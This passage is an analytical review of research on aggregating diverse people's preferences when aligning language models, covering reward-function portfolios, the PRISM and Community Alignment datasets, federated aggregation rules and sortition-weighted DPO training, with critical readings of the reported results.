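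In a simulated health programme where staff could contact only some of the beneficiaries at each step, three policies were enough to reach at least 60% of the best value for every $p$. The policies affected people of different ages and education levels differently, and staff could see these differences before choosing a policy. A 60% guarantee is weak, but it covers the worst $p$, and results may be better for other values.

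### Reward functions that match the disagreement

Portfolios require reward functions for the relevant people or qualities. The calibrated sets of reward functions from Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) can be built using only the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair. The developer trains one policy per reward function, and each function's weight determines how often the system uses the corresponding policy.

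A small set of reward functions is enough because a random sample can approximate the whole population's preferences. If a share $p$ of the population prefers one response to another, the share among $k$ people drawn at random and weighted equally has an average squared error of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 functions, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points, whatever the size of the population. The 2025 paper also proves that a small set can be accurate without including outliers. In its experiments, a training procedure that adds reward functions one at a time matched people's disagreements better than a single reward model did.

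But calibration on pairs of responses doesn't determine what people receive. The two populations that produce the same ten-person comparisons are both perfectly calibrated sets, yet policies trained on the first give M a return of 0.70 and N a return of 0.30, while policies trained on the second, in which nobody likes b best, give M 0.88 and N 0.18.

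## What do comparisons on data from diverse people show?

The ten people in the running example disagree about almost everything. Real people may disagree less, which would make the choice of rule matter less. Testing this requires data that record who made each judgement.

### Who gave the judgements?

The PRISM dataset covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Everyone filled in a survey about themselves, and all but about 100 then talked to chatbots and scored several candidate replies at each turn. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) paired replies from the same turn that had different scores, which gave 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people, an average of about 41 each.

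They also looked for a panel that matched American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with each category within a tenth of its true share. The largest they could form from the 1,394 people had 145 members, only 56 of them from PRISM's American sample. A larger panel was not possible because some kinds of people are too rare in PRISM.

Community Alignment has more people from fewer places, with over 200,000 pairwise judgements by more than 3,000 annotators in five countries, according to Wojtowicz and colleagues. Raj notes that its creators deliberately sampled candidate replies that differed from one another, which probably brings out more disagreement than two ordinary replies from one chatbot would. Wojtowicz and colleagues dropped everybody with fewer than 20 judgements, leaving 2,387 people with an average of 57 each. This removed at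 least a fifth of the annotators, who may differ from those who completed more judgements.

The same paper uses three datasets about moral decisions:

- **Kidney allocation:** people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, based on five features such as years of waiting. Each person made about 400 comparisons.
- **Food donations:** 19 people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a food charity, chose between possible recipients. Each made 45 comparisons.
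- **Trolley problems:** visitors to the Moral Machine website chose which of two groups of characters to save. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept only people with 100 to 500 responses and screened out bots.

Two survey datasets report answers by group instead of by individual. GlobalOpinionQA has 2,554 multiple-choice questions and gives the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer. OpinionQA does the same for demographic groups within the United States, such as Republicans or people who earn over $100,000. Respondents in each country answered only some of the GlobalOpinionQA questions, so anyone who wants every country's view on every question has to estimate the missing answers.

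### How much can the choice of rule matter?

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a list of feature weights to each person's choices and calculated how well different policies would serve each person on the questions in the data. Like pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare, random dictatorship leaves some people in Community Alignment worse off than a coin flip would.

The next table compares the datasets. Accuracy and log loss measure how well each person's fitted weights predicted choices not used in the fit. The last column is the share of the best attainable total welfare that a random dictatorship loses, with welfare measured relative to the coin flip.

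| Data | Comparisons per person | Accuracy | Log loss | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 0.285 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 74.5% | 0.512 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 0.447 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 1.005 | 41.8% |

The losses reflect how much people disagree. Suppose a share $s$ of people agree with the utilitarian choice on a question. The lottery makes that choice with probability $s$ and the opposite one otherwise, so its gain over a coin flip is $2s-1$ times the utilitarian gain. It therefore loses a fraction $2(1-s)$ of the utilitarian gain, which is zero when everyone agrees and 40% when 80% agree. With questions weighted by the total welfare at stake, the losses imply that people agree with the utilitarian choice 92% of the time in the kidney data and 79% of the time in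 the trolley data.

Wojtowicz and colleagues say that people in the kidney and food datasets mostly agree on whether each feature is good or bad but differ in how much they care about it, while people in the other two datasets often also disagree on which features are good. This seems to only partly explain the lottery's losses, because the lottery loses more in the food data than in Community Alignment. Two people may both want food to go to poorer recipients and to nearby ones, yet disagree when the poorer recipient lives further away.

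Some of the measured disagreement is error. The personal weights fitted to the trolley data have a higher log loss than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 50%. Random errors in the weights make people look more divided than they are, so the 41.8% is probably too high. The kidney estimates are much better. In that dataset, 23% of comparisons repeat a question the same person has already answered, and people changed their answer on 6.9% of these. So no model of an individual could predict more than 93.1% of the repeated choices, and the fitted weights predicted 89.9%.

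Welfare floors removed the losses on the Community Alignment dataset. They also lowered average welfare, mostly because a few people had to be raised to the floor. If one of those people left the dataset, everybody else would gain.

Requiring that everyone do at least as well as under a coin flip can be too strict to be useful. If two people want exactly opposite things, any policy that helps one of them hurts the other, so only the coin flip meets the requirement for both. The same happens in a larger population if people's weights point in enough different directions, which is plausible with 2,387 people and 15 features.

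Floors also depend on accurate estimates, since a person may seem to need protection only because their preferences were estimated wrongly. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's answers into two random halves and used each half to estimate how one person's participation affects another's welfare. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 on the kidney data, but only 0.39 on Community Alignment and 0.08 on the trolley problems. For Community Alignment, the paper's broad conclusion that some people lose out is believable, but its estimates of who causes whose losses are not reliable.

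### Does protecting the worst-off group help it?

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained the language model Gemma-2-2B under several rules for combining groups' rewards and compared the results. In federated training, each group keeps its data private and sends only rewards to a central server, which combines them. The groups were the countries in GlobalOpinionQA.

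Given a survey question, the model either estimates the share of a typical group that would choose each answer or ranks the answers. Each country's reward is higher the closer the output is to that country's opinions. The prompt doesn't name a country, so the model has to give all of them the same output. This makes the task a real aggregation problem, but the rewards measure how accurately the model describes opinions, not how useful its answers are.

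The server combined the rewards for each question in one of four ways:

- the average over countries,
- the lowest reward of any country,
- the highest reward of any country, or
- an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries with low rewards in earlier rounds.

The lowest-reward rule uses the lowest reward on each question, while the max-min objective described earlier maximizes the lowest group average over all questions. Suppose there are two questions and two countries. Under one policy, country A's rewards are 0.9 and 0.5, and country B's are 0.5 and 0.9. Under another, both countries get 0.65 on each question. The lowest-reward rule ranks the second policy higher, because the minimum on each question is 0.65 instead of 0.5, although both countries have a higher average, 0.7, under the first.

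In the 2025 experiments, the rules hardly differed when the task was estimating shares. When the reward was the Wasserstein distance (how far one distribution must shift to match the other, here scaled from 0 to 1), the average, lowest-reward and adaptive rules all gave an average distance of 0.05 across countries and 0.06 for the worst-served country. Rewarding the best-served country lowered the average to 0.03 but raised the worst-served country's distance to 0.07.

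The adaptive rule probably behaved the same as the average rule in this test. It uses a fairness index that equals 1 when every country gets the same reward, and it switches to the plain average whenever the index is at least 0.9. The index for this reward was 0.98 before reinforcement learning began, and the two rules' results are nearly identical.

On the ranking task, Srewa and colleagues claim that the adaptive rule gave the worst-served country the highest score, 0.61 for one of the rewards. In their results, 0.61 is the average over countries, and the worst-served country scored 0.45 under the adaptive rule, 0.47 under the plain average and 0.44 under the lowest-reward rule. They acknowledge that the survey data may be relatively easy to align across countries.

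Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, extended the comparison to OpinionQA and two more models, and raised the threshold for switching to the average from 0.9 to 0.99. Each cell below gives the average score over groups, then the worst group's score. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Task | Model | Average rule | Lowest-reward rule | Adaptive rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
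| Countries, estimating shares | Gemma-2-2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking | Gemma-2-2B | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |
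| US groups, estimating shares | Gemma-2-2B | 0.860, 0.823 | 0.858, 0.828 | 0.872, 0.842 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859, 0.824 | 0.856, 0.811 | 0.872, 0.841 |
| US groups, ranking | Gemma-2-2B | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.503, 0.315 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.499, 0.285 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424, 0.210 | 0.428, 0.237 | 0.450, 0.230 |

The adaptive rule has a higher average score than the average rule in ten of the eleven rows, but this lead is suspicious because the average rule trains directly for that score. If training worked perfectly, no other rule could have a higher average score, at least on the training questions. The lead must therefore come from how well each training run went, and the results include only one figure per configuration, with no error bars. The problem is clearest for the smallest model, whose average score for estimating countries' shares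 was 0.726 after training under the average rule, slightly below the 0.730 it had before any training.

The adaptive rule is also close to an average. When there are many groups, its formula is roughly a weighted average in which a group that is 0.1 behind another gets about 2.7 times as much weight. But Gemma's worst-served country finished only 0.018 behind the average country, which would give it about 20% more weight. Such a small change seems unlikely to raise every country's score by several points.

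The ranking results are better evidence of a real effect. In all six ranking tests, the lowest-reward rule gave the worst group a higher score than the average rule did, by 0.003 to 0.061. In three of the six, it also lowered the average score, by up to 0.075. Theory predicts this trade-off, and its consistency makes it more convincing than any single gap. However, in three of the five share-estimation tests, the lowest-reward rule gave the worst group a lower score than the average rule did.

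The main claim in *APPA* is that the adaptive rule improves the worst group's score by up to 28% over the average rule. This figure comes from Gemma's ranking of the countries' answers, where the adaptive rule scored 0.461 and the average rule 0.359. The untrained model scored 0.434, so most of that gap exists because training with the average rule lowered the score. The adaptive rule improved on the untrained model by 6%.

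Srewa and colleagues also report that training made the models fairer, but this depends on the measure. When Gemma estimated shares, the gap between the average country and the worst-served one was 0.010 before training. It grew to 0.027 under the average rule, 0.026 under the lowest-reward rule and 0.018 under the adaptive rule. But the fairness index rose from 0.94 to 0.97 under the average rule and to 0.999 under the other two. The index squares the differences between countries on each question, so a country that is always slightly behind barely affects it.

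Neither experiment tested Nash welfare, but the scores can be used to estimate when it would have made a difference. If every group's zero point is set at a score of 0, Nash welfare weights each group by the inverse of its score. On Gemma's estimates of countries' shares, the worst-served country would get only 3% more weight than a country with an average score, so maximizing the product of scores would produce almost the same policy as maximizing their sum. On Gemma's rankings for US groups, the worst-served group would get 68% more weight than a group with an average score, so the two rules could produce different policies.

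All these scores come from PluralLLM, a trained network that predicts each group's answers, partly to fill in questions a country never answered. Its predictions are used both as the training reward and to evaluate the results. If PluralLLM predicts a country's answers incorrectly, the language model learns the error and scores well for reproducing it.

### Choosing the labellers instead of the rule

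Sana and colleagues kept the ordinary training objective and changed whose labels it uses. Their method uses sortition, the lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. An algorithm builds a lottery over panels that satisfy the demographic quotas. It follows the leximin rule, which makes the lowest selection chance of any person as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

They used the lottery in two ways. The hard panel trains only on the comparisons of one randomly drawn panel of 145 people. The soft panel keeps everybody and weights each person by their chance of selection. If $L_i$ is the average training loss on person $i$'s comparisons, $\pi_i$ is that person's chance of selection, and panels have $k$ members, then

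$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i\in S}L_i\Big]=\frac1k\sum_i\pi_iL_i,$$

where $S$ is the random panel. Soft weighting therefore gives exactly the average of the objectives that all possible hard panels would use.

They used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on the two panels, on all of PRISM, unweighted, and on a subset of 230 people that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States. The test used 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, in random order.

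For all three model sizes, the order from best to worst was the hard panel, the US subset, the soft panel, all of PRISM, and the untrained model. With 8 billion parameters, the soft panel's answer beat the full-PRISM model's in 52.0% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The hard panel's answer beat the full-PRISM model's in 61.8% of comparisons and the US subset's in 57.6%.

Only the soft panel's 52% is a reasonable estimate of the effect of better representation, and even that comparison changes two things, because the soft panel also gives people equal influence however many comparisons they made. The hard panel has the same objective as the soft panel on average, so its extra lead must come from something else, which may be chance in which panel was drawn. Sana and colleagues trained on a single panel, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of questions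 but not the choice of panel.

The size of the training set may also matter, because the models trained on smaller sets ranked higher. The hard panel has 5,737 comparisons, the US subset 9,541 and the full set 57,750. All runs had the same number of training steps, so the hard panel's model trained on each comparison about 20 times and the full-PRISM model trained on each one twice. When Sana and colleagues shortened the runs on the small sets so that the models' parameters moved equally far, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. A model trained on a panel of 145 people drawn without quotas would be a more direct check, but the five models they ranked don't include one.

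Using GPT-5.2 as the judge adds more uncertainty. Its five rankings agreed well with each other (rank correlation 0.776), but this consistency doesn't show that Americans would rank the answers the same way.

Sortition with better quotas also leaves the aggregation rule unchanged, so a minority can still lose a perfectly representative vote. Suppose that group N supplied only 10% of the comparisons in the ten-person example, and a quota raised its share to the correct 30%. Answer a's win rate would fall from 90% to 70%, but a would still rank first and training would still end at a.

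### Do demographic groups capture the disagreement?

Quotas and survey groups both use demographic traits as a stand-in for preferences. OpinionQA gives some support for this. Before training, Gemma's estimates scored 0.763 for the average US group and 0.658 for the worst, so the groups' predicted answers differ. The same gap between countries was only 0.010. It would be odd if countries really differed less than groups within one country, so PluralLLM may be smoothing out differences between countries when it predicts missing answers. The aggregation rules would then produce similar results.

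Evidence from individuals is limited. Wang and colleagues' film experiment suggests that people's traits carry some information about their taste, while Raj's test of traits on PRISM covered only scoring habits. Raj's pooled reward model, trained on data from 1,113 PRISM participants, correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others. The errors on the remaining 36% could come from disagreement between people, inconsistent answers or a weak model, and these data are not enough to tell which.

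The way researchers define groups can also hide people. The groups in OpinionQA overlap, so the same man can count as male, white, Protestant, Republican and Southern. An average over groups gives a small category as much weight as a large one. The quotas in the sortition experiment apply to one trait at a time, so a panel can have the right numbers of women and Catholics but no Catholic women.
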